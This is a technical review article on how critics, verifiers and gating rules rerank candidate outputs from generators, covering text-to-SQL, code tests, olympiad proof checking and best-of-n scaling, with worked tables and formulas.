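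A narrow margin suggests that the vote may be wrong, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling which plan is right. The judge overrode 43% of the correct winners in the closest votes, its worst rate. Close votes probably include many tasks where the plans are hard to tell apart, which makes them difficult for both the generator and the judge. Limits based on the critic's own scores use different information and may do better.

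### Losses on the hardest questions

A trained critic can also reduce accuracy most on hard questions. Kelkar and colleagues varied the threshold, the lead in score that a candidate needed before their SQL critic could promote it. At low thresholds, where the critic decides most of the order, EditSQL's accuracy rose most on easy questions and dropped substantially on extra hard ones. The best overall result came from a high threshold, 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed the loss on extra hard questions.

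This fits Kelkar and colleagues' suspicion that the critic works largely by matching words. They add that generators trained on Spider, which has many complex queries, are probably biased towards complexity, and that the critic may correct this bias on easy questions. If so, the same correction could do harm on extra hard questions, where the correct query is complex and a simpler one looks more like the question. The judge on DisasterBench had the opposite bias, towards longer plans. A critic biased in either direction will override correct answers on the questions where that bias is wrong.

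None of these SQL results measures surface similarity directly, but a historical linguistics study does. *Improved Neural Protoform Reconstruction via Reflex Prediction* (Lu, Wang and Mortensen, 2024) trained a generator to propose forms of a lost ancestral word from its modern descendants. A separately trained critic then predicted the modern words from each proposed form. Forms scored higher when the critic predicted more of these words correctly. The system added this score, multiplied by a weight, to the generator's own.

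On 1,754 Latin words, the critic raised the rank of the correct form 109 times and lowered it 61 times. On 1,033 Middle Chinese words, it raised the rank 84 times and lowered it 32 times. Only some of these rank changes altered the answer that the system returned.

Lu and colleagues then checked whether the system's wrong form was closer to the modern words than the correct form. For Latin, it was closer in 61% of the cases where the critic had lowered the correct form's rank, and in 47% of the other errors, where the critic had raised the correct form but not to the top, or had left its rank unchanged. For Middle Chinese, the difference was small when they counted mismatched sounds and larger when they also considered how similar the sounds were.

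In one Latin case, the correct form was *asthma*, with a "t" sound that most of the modern languages have lost, but the system returned *asma*, which is identical to the Spanish word. A critic can easily derive the Spanish *asma* from a Latin *asma*, so the candidate that looks most like its descendants gets a high score even when the older word was different. Lu and colleagues give a similar explanation. This case is evidence that similarity to the input can mislead a critic, although their critic works differently from one that compares a question with a query.

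### Tests that share the program's mistake

A critic is most useful when its mistakes differ from the generator's. In programming, a system can use a language model to write tests, run every candidate program on them, and return the program that passes the most. If the programs and tests reflect the same misunderstanding, a wrong program can pass.

*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) created such misunderstandings by adding one false sentence to each programming problem. On the benchmarks HumanEval+ and MBPP, the sentence guaranteed that the input was already sorted. On LiveCodeBench, it limited inputs to at most 100 items. The generator wrote 64 programs for each problem, and a language model, also prompted rather than trained for the task, read the same altered problem and wrote the tests. A program counted as correct if it passed the original problem's hidden tests, which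 were unchanged.

The false sentence changed the tests the model wrote. With no added sentence, 40.6% of the largest Qwen model's HumanEval+ tests with a list as input used an unsorted list. The share fell to 21.8% with the false sentence but was 41.8% with a true but irrelevant one, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

He and colleagues counted a "trap" whenever the system returned a wrong program although the pool contained a correct one. They tested 11 combinations of generator and benchmark, and the false sentence made traps more common in every one, by 4.3 percentage points overall. These are four of the 11:

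| Generator and benchmark | First sample correct (%), without → with false sentence | Chosen program correct (%) | Correct program in pool (%) | Traps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, HumanEval+ | 83.7 → 69.4 | 85.8 → 72.0 | 90.5 → 84.0 | 4.7 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval+ | 83.2 → 70.4 | 86.7 → 73.3 | 95.3 → 86.7 | 8.7 → 13.3 |
| Qwen-7B, MBPP | 65.6 → 57.4 | 72.6 → 64.7 | 83.6 → 84.0 | 11.0 → 19.3 |
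| Qwen-32B, LiveCodeBench | 74.5 → 66.6 | 86.4 → 80.3 | 91.2 → 88.4 | 4.8 → 8.2 |

He and colleagues count as traps both wrong overrides and recoverable errors that the system failed to fix, and they do not separate the two. Choosing by tests still helped in all 11 combinations. On average, the chosen program beat the first sample by 10.1 points with the false sentence and 7.7 points without it. The sentence hurt the first samples more than the chosen programs, and it gave the tests more errors to fix.

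The system's tie-breaking rule suggests that wrong overrides come from faulty tests, meaning tests that a correct program fails. When several programs pass the same number of tests, the system picks the one the generator wrote first. A correct first program passes every valid test, so no other program can beat it unless a test is faulty. Missing tests can leave an error in place, but they can't cause the system to replace a correct first program.

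He et al. describe a case that seems to involve such a test. A HumanEval problem requires the program to check which numbers in a list are even. The chosen program stopped at the first even number and treated everything after it as even, while a correct program in the same pool checked the whole list and got a lower score. A correct program can score lower only if at least one test was wrong. The case illustrates the effect of the false sentence less clearly, because the shortcut also fails on sorted lists such as 2, 3.

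A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that the tests were at fault. He and colleagues kept the programs that Qwen-7B had written for the altered HumanEval+ problems and removed the false sentence only from the prompt for writing tests. The trap rate fell by 2.9 points when Qwen-7B wrote the tests, 7.9 points when Qwen-32B did and 4.3 points when GPT-4o-mini did. The candidate pools were the same, so the change must have come from the tests.

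Writing more tests from the altered problem helped much less. Going from five tests to 30 left the trap rate on HumanEval+ unchanged and lowered it by 2.6 points on MBPP. An audit by He and colleagues helped more. A language model read the original problem and each candidate program, and looked for assumptions that the problem did not justify. They used this audit only on problems where the test results suggested a high risk of a trap, and they also added some newly written programs to the pool.

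Accuracy on HumanEval+ rose from 77.0% to 81.8%, and to 82.4% when the model audited each program from several angles. The percentages fit a set of 148 problems, so the larger gain was eight problems. New programs alone, still selected using the original tests, had added only 0.7 points. In a separate comparison, the audit reached 81.1% with the original problem and 80.4% with the false sentence left in. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking a different question about the programs, and only a little from hiding the false sentence.

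### Overrides that only look wrong

Some of the programs that failed the hidden tests were arguably correct. If a problem guarantees that its input is sorted, a program that relies on the guarantee does what the problem asked. It fails the hidden tests because they were written for the original problem, which lacks the guarantee. If a critic switched from a fully general program to one that uses the guarantee, the switch would count as a wrong override, but a user who had written the guarantee might disagree.

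An override can also look wrong only because the label recognises just one of several acceptable answers. Sternlicht and Hope (2025), in *CHIMERA*, show how this happens with suggestions for research ideas. They collected more than 28,000 examples of scientists combining ideas or drawing inspiration from another field, and trained a model to predict the missing half of each combination. For each question, the model ranked 12,751 possible ideas, and the label was the one that a particular paper had used. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, then reordered the model's top 20.

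The judge's reranking raised the share of cases with the labelled idea in the top ten from 17.8% to 19.2%, but lowered the share with it in the top three from 11.0% to 10.0%. Sternlicht and Hope examined 30 cases where the judge had lowered the labelled idea's rank and found two common patterns.

In one case, several answers were reasonable. The question asked what could inspire more rational decisions by language models, and the labelled answer was "principles of rational decision-making". The judge moved that answer from second place to sixth. Its first-ranked answer was a framework from game theory about how many steps ahead people reason. This answer is more specific and arguably better.

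In the other pattern, the list contained near-copies of the labelled answer. One label was "direct preference optimization", a method for training language models on people's preferences. The judge moved it from third place to fifth and ranked "Direct Preference Optimization for preference alignment" first, followed by two other phrases that named the same method. This counted as a worse ranking when scored against the label, even though a reader would have found the right method at the top.

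Sternlicht and Hope do not say how many of the 30 cases fit each pattern, so it is unclear how much of the drop in the top three was only apparent. They also asked researchers to rank suggestions for 100 questions by helpfulness. The system's first suggestion after reordering ranked close to the labelled answer and ahead of the other methods' suggestions, which supports the view that the labels undercount good answers. But the researchers did not compare the system's suggestions before and after the judge reordered them, so the study can't show that the judge's changes were harmless.

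Questions with one definite answer leave less room for this, although exact matching still counts a switch to an equivalent query as a wrong override. Inan and colleagues compared results on OVERNIGHT rather than exact queries, and in both of their examples the critic's query has a different meaning from the correct one. Comparing results can also miss a real wrong override. If nobody in the database started a job in 2004, for example, the critic's query for "before 2005" would return the right people. An estimated 17% of OVERNIGHT's labels are also incorrect, which may partly explain a net loss of three questions about publications.

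Chen and colleagues used exact matching on DisasterBench, so a harmless change in the order of independent steps counted as an error. They examined 60 cases where a plan scored as wrong had won the vote over a correct one. In 57 cases, the winning plan contained a real mistake, such as a wrong tool or input. In the other three, only the order of the steps differed. A language model proposed these labels, and three reviewers, who could see them, agreed with all 60.

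That check covered the vote's mistakes but not the judge's. Of the 175 plans that the judge wrongly promoted, 20.6% used the same sequence of tools as the reference, and only 2.9% also had all the right inputs. A plan with its steps in a different order could fail those comparisons too, but reordering can't explain the 52.6% that had more steps than the correct plan. A few of the extra steps may be legitimate, since Chen and colleagues found one reference plan, outside their main analysis, that seems to lack a conversion step included in similar plans. Even so, 85 of the 175 overrides, nearly half, would have to have been wrongly counted as errors for the judge to match the vote.

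## Rules that limit when a critic may override

A gate takes the critic's scores and the generator's top prediction and outputs either "keep" or "replace". The gates described here are short rules with one or two numbers to set, so a developer can change them without retraining the critic.

Inan and colleagues looked at their critic's errors on training questions and wrote one rule for each of two situations they found. In one, every candidate scored below 0.5, so the critic rated even the best one as probably wrong. In the other, at least two candidates had very high and nearly equal scores. A later rule, from 2023, checks only the score of the top prediction.

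```
top    = the generator's first choice
best   = the candidate with the highest critic score
second = the candidate with the second-highest critic score

Minimum-score rule:
    if score(best) > 0.5: return best
    otherwise: return top

Margin rule:
    if score(best) - score(second) > 0.001: return best
    otherwise: return top

Doubt rule:
    if score(top) < 0.5: return best
    otherwise: return top
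```

The rules can disagree, as these made-up scores show. Candidate A is always the top prediction.

| Question | A | B | C | Critic without a gate | Minimum-score rule | Margin rule | Doubt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.10 | B | A | B | B |
| 2 | 0.9960 | 0.9965 | 0.02 | B | B | A | A |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.05 | B | B | B | A |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.9970 | 0.9975 | C | C | A | C |
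| 5 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.04 | B | B | B | B |

Question 4 shows a weakness in the margin rule. The critic scores A at only 0.20, but the rule keeps A because B and C are almost tied. If B and C are two versions of the same correct query, the system misses an easy fix. Measuring the highest-scoring candidate's lead over the generator's top prediction, instead of over the second-best candidate, would avoid this.

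The margin is also hard to reach when scores are near 1. No score can exceed 1, so if two candidates both score at least 0.999, neither can lead by more than 0.001, and the rule keeps the top prediction.

### Results for the first two rules

Inan and colleagues tested the minimum-score and margin rules separately and, on two datasets, also together. When the rules are combined, the critic may replace the top prediction only if both allow it. In the table above, both allow it on questions 3 and 5.

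| Dataset | Generator alone (%) | Critic without a gate (%) | Minimum-score rule (%) | Margin rule (%) | Both rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 89.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| GEO | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| OVERNIGHT | 82.1 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 83.2 | Not reported |

On ATIS, using the critic with both rules gave four more correct answers out of 448 than using it without them. On GEO, the critic's whole gain came from the margin rule and was two of the 280 questions, too few to show that the rule works.

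On OVERNIGHT, the margin rule lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 83.2%, and it did worse than the ungated critic in six of the eight domains. One of the two exceptions was publications, where the critic alone lowered accuracy from the generator's 80.7% to 80.1%, and the margin rule raised it to 82.0%. The rule helped there by limiting a harmful critic, as a gate should, but it also blocked useful changes in other domains.

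The situation in question 4 may explain part of the loss. The OVERNIGHT runs used 25 candidates per question and the other runs used ten, so near-ties between two rivals were probably more common on OVERNIGHT. OVERNIGHT also accepts any query that returns the right result, so both rivals in a near-tie could be correct. Inan and colleagues did not examine this.

The researchers set the margin to 0.001 once and used it for every dataset, because a margin chosen to maximise accuracy on the evaluation questions could overfit them. This precaution was sensible, but it didn't extend to the choice of rules. They reported test accuracy for each combination of rules, and the headline result for each dataset comes from the best combination.

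### Bertrand-DR's swap rule

Bertrand-DR, a reranker by Kelkar and colleagues, starts with the SQL generator's ranking and works from the bottom of the list to the top. It moves a candidate up one place only if the candidate's score exceeds that of the one just above it by at least a threshold t.

```
for i from the last position up to the second:
    if score(i) >= score(i - 1) + t:
        swap the candidates at positions i and i - 1
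return the candidate in first position
```

At t = 0, the candidate with the highest score always reaches the top. An infinite t switches the critic off.

Between these extremes, the result can depend on candidates in the middle of the list. Suppose the generator ranks A, B and C in that order, and the critic scores them 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90.

| Threshold t | C against B (lead of 0.30) | Next comparison | Returned |
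|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Swap | C against A (lead of 0.80): swap | C |
| 0.40 | No swap | B against A (lead of 0.50): swap | B |
| 0.68 | No swap | B against A (lead of 0.50): no swap | A |

With t = 0.40, the system returns B, which is neither the generator's first choice nor the critic's. With t = 0.68, it returns A even though C leads A by 0.80, because C's lead over B is too small. Removing B from the list would let C win. A rule that compared each candidate directly with the top prediction would avoid this problem.

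Kelkar and colleagues tried different thresholds and kept the most accurate for each parser, which were 0.10 for the GNN parser and 0.68 for EditSQL. Since no score exceeds 1, EditSQL's critic cannot override a top prediction that scores above 0.32, while GNN's critic can override any that scores below 0.90. GNN's critic could therefore override much more easily, which fits GNN's much larger gain. The researchers expect every parser to need its own threshold, depending on how the parser and its critic compare in strength.

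A tuned threshold can fit chance features of the questions used for tuning. To reduce this risk, Kelkar and colleagues chose the threshold on half of Spider's development questions and measured accuracy on the other half. This is a good procedure, but the full set has only 1,034 questions, so EditSQL's gain of 0.9 points would be about five questions on half of it. On Spider's separate test set, GNN with the critic scored 54.6%. Kelkar and colleagues give no test score for GNN without the critic or for EditSQL with it, so neither parser's gain is checked on entirely new questions.

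### Checking the top prediction first

The doubt rule comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing*. They trained a critic to estimate whether a SQL query answers a question correctly, mainly to flag errors. They also used its scores to rerank up to five queries per question from each of the parsers SmBoP, RESDSQL and NatSQL. They tested one version that reranked every list and another that reranked a list only if the top query scored below 0.5.

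| | SmBoP (%) | RESDSQL (%) | NatSQL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser alone | 75.1 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Rerank every list | 72.2 | 75.7 | 72.5 |
| Rerank only if the top query scores below 0.5 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 73.9 |
| Correct query in the list | 80.5 | 86.6 | 81.1 |

Reranking every list lowered SmBoP's score by 2.9 points and RESDSQL's by 2.2. The gate recovered nearly all of the loss for RESDSQL and about half for SmBoP. NatSQL gained 1.2 points when every list was reranked and 2.6 with the gate. The gate therefore beat unrestricted reranking with all three parsers, but SmBoP and RESDSQL still scored highest without reranking.

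The parsers may have differed because the critic's flags were more reliable for some than for others. In a separate test, which used cut-offs chosen for accuracy instead of a fixed 0.5, 57% of the SmBoP queries that the critic flagged were wrong, compared with 62% for RESDSQL and 69% for NatSQL. More than four in ten flagged SmBoP queries were therefore correct, and reranking could replace them with wrong ones. The reranking results follow the same order, though three parsers are too few to establish a pattern. NatSQL was also the weakest parser, so it had the fewest correct answers to lose.

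Chen and colleagues attribute SmBoP's result to differences between its training and test candidates. SmBoP, which builds queries by combining smaller pieces, produced more varied errors than the other parsers in the training data but behaved less consistently on the test questions.

Better training data can partly replace a gate. Critics usually learn from the mistakes a parser makes on questions it has already trained on. Chen and colleagues instead divided the training databases into two halves, trained the parser on each half, and collected its mistakes on the other. Without a gate, a critic trained on these mistakes raised NatSQL's accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5%, while a critic trained in the usual way lowered it to 71.2%.

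A critic that is poor at choosing a replacement may still be good at noticing that something is wrong. Chen and colleagues simulated a system that sends flagged queries to a user, who always corrects the ones that are wrong. SmBoP reached 95% accuracy after 356 such requests with the critic's flags, compared with 412 using the better of two measures of the parser's own uncertainty. The same critic had lowered SmBoP's accuracy when it picked the replacement itself. Where a person is available, a gate could therefore have a third output, "ask", for cases where the top prediction looks wrong but no alternative is reliable. (Real users would make mistakes too, so the simulation shows the most that such a system could gain.)

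### Overriding only after a tie

*SIRIUS-SQL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that keeps the first selection stage's choice by default and lets a second stage intervene only when the first can't separate its leading candidates.

The system gathers up to 32 SQL queries per question from two language models, one trained for SQL and one general. The first stage adds two scores for each query. One measures how often the values in its result also appear in the results of other queries, and the other comes from a trained critic that compares pairs of queries with different results. The query with the highest total becomes the default answer.

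The gate then checks several conditions:

```
allow the second stage only if
    the two leading candidates tie exactly on the total score,
    and on the pairwise critic's score,
    and on another score based on agreement between results,
    and the queries return between two and six distinct results,
    and no result comes from more than eight queries
```

If all of these hold, the second stage compares the structure of the queries, such as which tables and columns they use and whether they group or sort the rows. For each tied result, it counts how many different combinations of model and prompt produced a query with the same structure. It replaces the default only if more combinations support a rival. This stage uses fixed rules and makes no further calls to a language model.

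On BIRD's 1,534 development questions, Luo and colleagues compared the parts of the selector using the same candidates:

| Selector | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pairwise critic alone | 74.32 |
| Agreement between result values alone | 75.03 |
| Sum of the two scores | 75.68 |
| Sum, with the gate and second stage | 75.88 |

The last step yields a net gain of three correct answers. The gate opens on roughly 5% to 10% of questions, or about 77 to 153, so the second stage either changed few answers or made changes that mostly cancelled out. Luo and colleagues don't report separately how many wrong answers it fixed and how many correct ones it overrode. The gate adds no calls to a language model, so they describe it as a free improvement, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is thin.

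Overriding the first stage on an exact tie is fairly safe, because the first stage's scores don't favor its default over the other leading candidates, so replacing it discards little information. But a gate that allows overrides only on exact ties can't recover much of the oracle gap. Combining the two scores in the first stage added 0.65 points over agreement alone, more than three times as much as the gate added.

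### How strict a gate should be

When the candidates and scores are fixed, a stricter gate can only remove overrides. It removes fixes as well as wrong overrides, so whether it helps depends on how many of each it removes.

Ma and Zhang tested an override rule on competition mathematics. Their system took a majority vote over 16 answers, then had the same model write eight programs to solve the problem. It replaced the vote only if at least k of the programs agreed on a different answer. Raising k from five to six cut wrong overrides from 0.67 to zero per 100 cases and fixes from 2.81 to 2.59. Because wrong overrides were already at zero, raising k to seven or eight only reduced the fixes further.

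Suppose that a wrong override costs c times as much as a missed fix. Making the gate stricter is then worthwhile if

c × (wrong overrides removed) > fixes removed.

For the step from five programs to six, this means 0.67c > 0.22. The two rules are about equal if a wrong override is a third as bad as a missed fix, and six is clearly better if both errors are equally bad. These are small counts from 150 questions, so the best value of k could easily differ on another set.

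A stricter gate also doesn't necessarily make the remaining overrides more reliable. When Ma and Zhang used answers from a more accurate model instead of programs, the share of overrides that were fixes fell from 84% with seven answers in agreement to 54% with all eight. This may be chance, since the unanimous overrides came from only five questions. Even if the remaining overrides are no more reliable, a gate can reduce harm by making fewer changes.

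### When a rejection leaves nothing to submit

Keeping the top prediction is a safe default because the system always has an answer to return. Some systems instead reject every candidate that scores below a threshold and return nothing if none passes.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested this kind of filter on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using existing attempts by one coding agent. A language model had estimated the probability that each attempt was correct. The filter kept attempts above a threshold, and the system submitted one of them at random. With a single attempt and no filter, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues. A threshold of 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, which means it rejected 23% of the correct attempts.

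With one attempt, a filter can't raise this score because there is no other candidate to choose. It could still be worth using if a faulty change to the software were worse than no change, but the benchmark counts both as failures. A gate that submitted the only attempt even when the filter rejected it would have left the score at 32.5%.

The best threshold rose with the number of attempts. Iyengar's method, which chooses the threshold from a sample of labelled issues, picked no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. To see why, suppose a third of attempts are correct. A lenient filter accepts 95% of correct attempts and 60% of wrong ones, and a strict filter accepts 70% and 20%. The chance of success is the chance that at least one attempt passes the filter, multiplied by the share of passing attempts that are correct.

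| Attempts | No filter (%) | Lenient filter (%) | Strict filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 32 | 23 |
| 2 | 33 | 41 | 38 |
| 4 | 33 | 44 | 53 |

With few attempts, the strict filter often rejects everything. With four, at least one attempt passes 84% of the time, and its ability to exclude wrong attempts matters more. (The example assumes that all issues are equally hard, which real ones are not.)

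Averaged over one to 16 attempts, a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 2.62 points below the best threshold for each number of attempts, and using no filter scored 3.58 points below. Iyengar's best method, which allowed for the critic being more lenient on easy issues, came within 0.33 points. A simpler version, which assumed the same error rates for every issue, picked too strict a threshold for 16 attempts and scored 2.36 points below the best.

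Submitting the attempt with the highest score did better still, matching the best threshold when there was one attempt and beating every threshold Iyengar tried when there were two or more. A threshold treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 as equal if both pass, while ranking uses the difference. So a system that must return one of several candidates has little reason to filter by threshold and then choose at random. Any threshold it does use also needs rechecking when the generator changes.

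### When an acceptance ends the search

A false acceptance can do more harm than a false rejection if it stops the system from searching. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from NVIDIA's Nemotron models that searches for written proofs of olympiad problems. The system generates hundreds of proofs, checks them, and uses the criticisms to write improved versions, for up to eight rounds.

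Two specially trained versions of Nemotron each judge every proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give it full marks. Once it accepts one, it finishes the current round and stops searching on that problem, even if the proof is wrong. A correct proof that it rejects stays in the pool, where its high average score makes it a likely starting point for the next round. That proof can still be the final submission if the system never accepts one.

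Moshkov and colleagues compared acceptance rules on 300 proofs from a run on 30 practice problems. A jury of three other language models graded the proofs, and only those with full marks counted as correct. The published rates imply that 123 were correct and 177 were wrong.

| Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted (%) | Correct proofs rejected (%) | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs accepted |
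|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 | 2 | 23 |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 | 30 | 50 |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 | 45 | 85 |

Relaxing the rule from 16 to 14 would let through 27 more correct proofs and 28 more wrong ones. The sample deliberately included many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the error rates would differ over the whole search. The 95% interval for the 17% figure runs from 6.5% to 27.9%.

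If false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful, the 12-of-16 rule is the best of the three, because it judges 217 of the 300 proofs correctly, compared with 198 for unanimity. Unanimity produces 43 fewer false acceptances than the 12-of-16 rule but 62 more false rejections, so it is better only if a false acceptance is at least 1.4 times as harmful as a false rejection (62 / 43). That seems likely in a search that stops at the first accepted proof and keeps the rejected ones.

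The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. The stricter of the two versions, used alone, accepted eight wrong proofs even when all eight of its judgements had to agree. Requiring the other version to agree as well removed six of them, while requiring the original, more lenient Nemotron model to agree removed only two. When Moshkov and colleagues required all three models to agree, the third model rejected two more correct proofs and no more wrong ones.

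All three models gave the last two wrong proofs full marks every time, so no rule based on these judgements could have rejected them without also rejecting correct proofs. One had only a minor formal gap, but the other's conclusion has an explicit counterexample.

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff. It accepted proofs for four of the six problems, and the official graders gave each one full marks. On the other two, it searched until the deadline without accepting a proof, and its best remaining attempts received one point each.

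## More candidates and stronger generators

Adding a candidate to the pool can't remove a correct one, so oracle accuracy never falls as the pool grows, but the accuracy of the returned answer can fall. Iyengar shows the gap between the two with a public collection of 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, oracle accuracy climbed to 98% while the accuracy of a majority vote stayed near 43%.

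Adding candidates makes it more likely that the pool contains a correct answer, but also that it contains a wrong one the critic scores highly. The first effect matters more in small pools, which often have no correct answer. Once nearly every pool has several correct answers, accuracy depends on what fraction of the critic's highest-scoring candidates are correct, and more sampling doesn't improve that fraction.

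### Choosing at random among accepted candidates

Consider again a system that returns a random accepted candidate and fails if the critic accepts none. Let p be the probability that a sample is correct, t the true accept rate and f the false accept rate. The probability that a sample is both correct and accepted is a = tp, and the overall probability that the critic accepts a sample is s = a + f(1 − p).

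The critic accepts at least one of n candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Each accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many there are, so a random pick from them is too. Multiplying the two gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. If p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then a = 0.27, s = 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34, and the ceiling is 0.27 / 0.34, or 79.4%.

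| Candidates | Critic accepts at least one (%) | Success (%) | Oracle accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 27 | 30 |
| 2 | 56 | 45 | 51 |
| 4 | 81 | 64 | 76 |
| 8 | 96 | 77 | 94 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 79 | 99.7 |

After 16 candidates, another thousand would add only about a tenth of a point.

At the ceiling, there are 27 correct picks for every seven wrong ones. Halving the false accept rate to 0.05 would raise the ceiling to 89%, whereas accepting every correct candidate (t = 1) would raise it only to 81%. A developer who can draw many samples should therefore focus mostly on reducing false accepts.

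Those false accepts lower the success rate more when there are more candidates. A critic that accepted no wrong candidates would succeed 72% of the time with four candidates, about seven points more than the critic in the table. With 16 candidates, the difference would be 20 points.

The formula also implies that a system can stop at the first accepted candidate, since a later one is no more likely to be right. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. Stopping early used 5% to 25% less than the full budget and gave about the same success rate. Using the saved budget on problems that still had no accepted program raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average.

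### Repeated answers and uneven questions

The formula assumes that the candidates for a given question are independent, so one candidate's correctness and verdict carry no information about another's. Near-copies break this assumption. If 16 SQL samples contain only three or four distinct queries, as they did on average in *ReToolSQL*, the critic will probably give copies of the same query the same verdict, so the pool behaves like a much smaller one. Iyengar does not model duplicates and warns that they may bias the predictions, especially for large pools.

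Questions also differ in difficulty, so plugging an average p into the formula gives the wrong answer. A generator might be right 59% of the time on half the questions and 1% of the time on the other half, which still averages 30%. With the same critic as before, the ceiling is 93% for the easy half and 8% for the hard half, so overall accuracy levels off at 51% instead of 79%. On the hard questions, there are 99 wrong candidates for every correct one, and the critic accepts about ten of the wrong ones.

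Real questions vary in difficulty about this much. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give an oracle accuracy of 96%, but it was actually 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

The critic's error rates vary from question to question as well. For most CodeContests problems, no wrong programs passed the public example tests, but for a few problems, many did. Accuracy can keep rising on the first kind of problem long after it has levelled off on the second, so average accuracy may flatten gradually and never show a clear ceiling.

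Drawing candidates from a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Across MATH problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, compared with the roughly five points expected if their failures were independent. Software agents' failures also overlap. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and found 26 that no system solved.

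### When the highest score wins

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring candidate rather than a random accepted one. In a large pool, its accuracy therefore depends on how often the very highest-scoring candidates are correct, and these may be only a few percent of the pool.

Here is a made-up critic whose scores fall into three bins. The generator is right half the time.

| Score | Share of all candidates that are correct and in this bin | Share that are wrong and in this bin | Chance that a candidate in this bin is correct |
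|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.05 | 90% |
| High | 0.01 | 0.02 | 33% |

The system picks at random from the highest bin that contains any candidates. All n candidates land in the low bin with probability 0.47ⁿ, and none lands in the high bin with probability 0.97ⁿ. So

accuracy = 0.47ⁿ × 0.085 + (0.97ⁿ − 0.47ⁿ) × 0.90 + (1 − 0.97ⁿ) × 0.333.

| Candidates | Pool contains a high-scoring candidate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Oracle accuracy (%) |
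|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 11 | 79.5 | 93.8 |
| 32 | 62 | 54.7 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 98 | 34.5 | 100.0 |

With four candidates, the best score usually falls in the middle bin, where scores are reliable. With 128, almost every pool contains a high-scoring candidate, and two thirds of those high-scoring candidates are wrong. Choosing the top-scoring candidate from 128 is therefore much less accurate than taking a single answer without reranking.

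This critic would do well on an ordinary test, since it scores a random correct candidate above a random wrong one 87% of the time, counting ties as half. If the system picked at random from all candidates in the middle and high bins, its accuracy would approach 87%, so in this case ignoring the ranking between those two bins is much better than following it.

Iyengar found the opposite on SWE-bench Verified, where choosing the highest-scoring candidate beat every threshold once there were two or more attempts. Which rule is better depends on whether the critic is more or less reliable for its highest scores than for accepted candidates in general. Weaver, a score that combines many critics, shows both outcomes. Choosing the candidate with the highest Weaver score reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by prompted judges. On GPQA's science questions, it reached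 about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per candidate.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that their six-billion-parameter models became more accurate on grade-school mathematics as the verifier ranked more solutions per problem, up to 400, after which accuracy started to decline. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Their default of 100 solutions gave most of the benefit with a quarter of the computation.

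### Predicting where accuracy turns

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the best-scoring correct candidate and the best-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy if a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. What happens in very large pools depends instead on which group has more candidates at extremely high scores. The two conditions can point in opposite directions, which gives four patterns:

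| In a random pair, the higher score usually goes to | Extremely high scores mostly go to | Accuracy as candidates are added |
|---|---|---|
| The correct candidate | Correct candidates | Rises towards 100% |
| The correct candidate | Wrong candidates | Rises, then falls |
| The wrong candidate | Correct candidates | Falls, then rises |
| The wrong candidate | Wrong candidates | Falls towards zero |

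If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The mean matters most in small pools. In large ones the spread takes over, so wrong candidates win in the end if their scores vary more, even when their average is lower. The two maximums are about equal at

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. This marks where the wrong candidates catch up, which need not be exactly where accuracy peaks.

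Suppose correct candidates' scores average one point higher than wrong candidates' scores and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong candidates is 1.2, n* is about 270,000. It falls to about 260 at 1.3 and to 7 at 1.5. Small errors in estimating the spread make the formula nearly useless for precise forecasts, but it explains well enough why some critics break down early and others never seem to.

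Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on a collection with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more. This combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows, and some of the measured curves followed that pattern.

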